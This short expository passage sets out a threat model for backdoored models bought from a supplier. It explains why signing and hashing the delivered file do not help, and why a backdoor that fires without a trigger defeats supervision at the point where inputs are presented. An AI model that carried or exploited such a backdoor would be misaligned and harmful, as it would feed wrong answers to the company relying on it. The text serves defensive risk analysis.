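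A backdoored model from a supplier becomes the main concern when a company protects its own systems well but can't verify how the supplier trained the model. Signing and hashing the delivered file won't help, because the backdoor is already in it. The danger is greatest where somebody connected with the supplier could profit from wrong answers and present the trigger. If the backdoor works without a trigger, nobody has to present one, so supervising the point where inputs are presented would not stop it.
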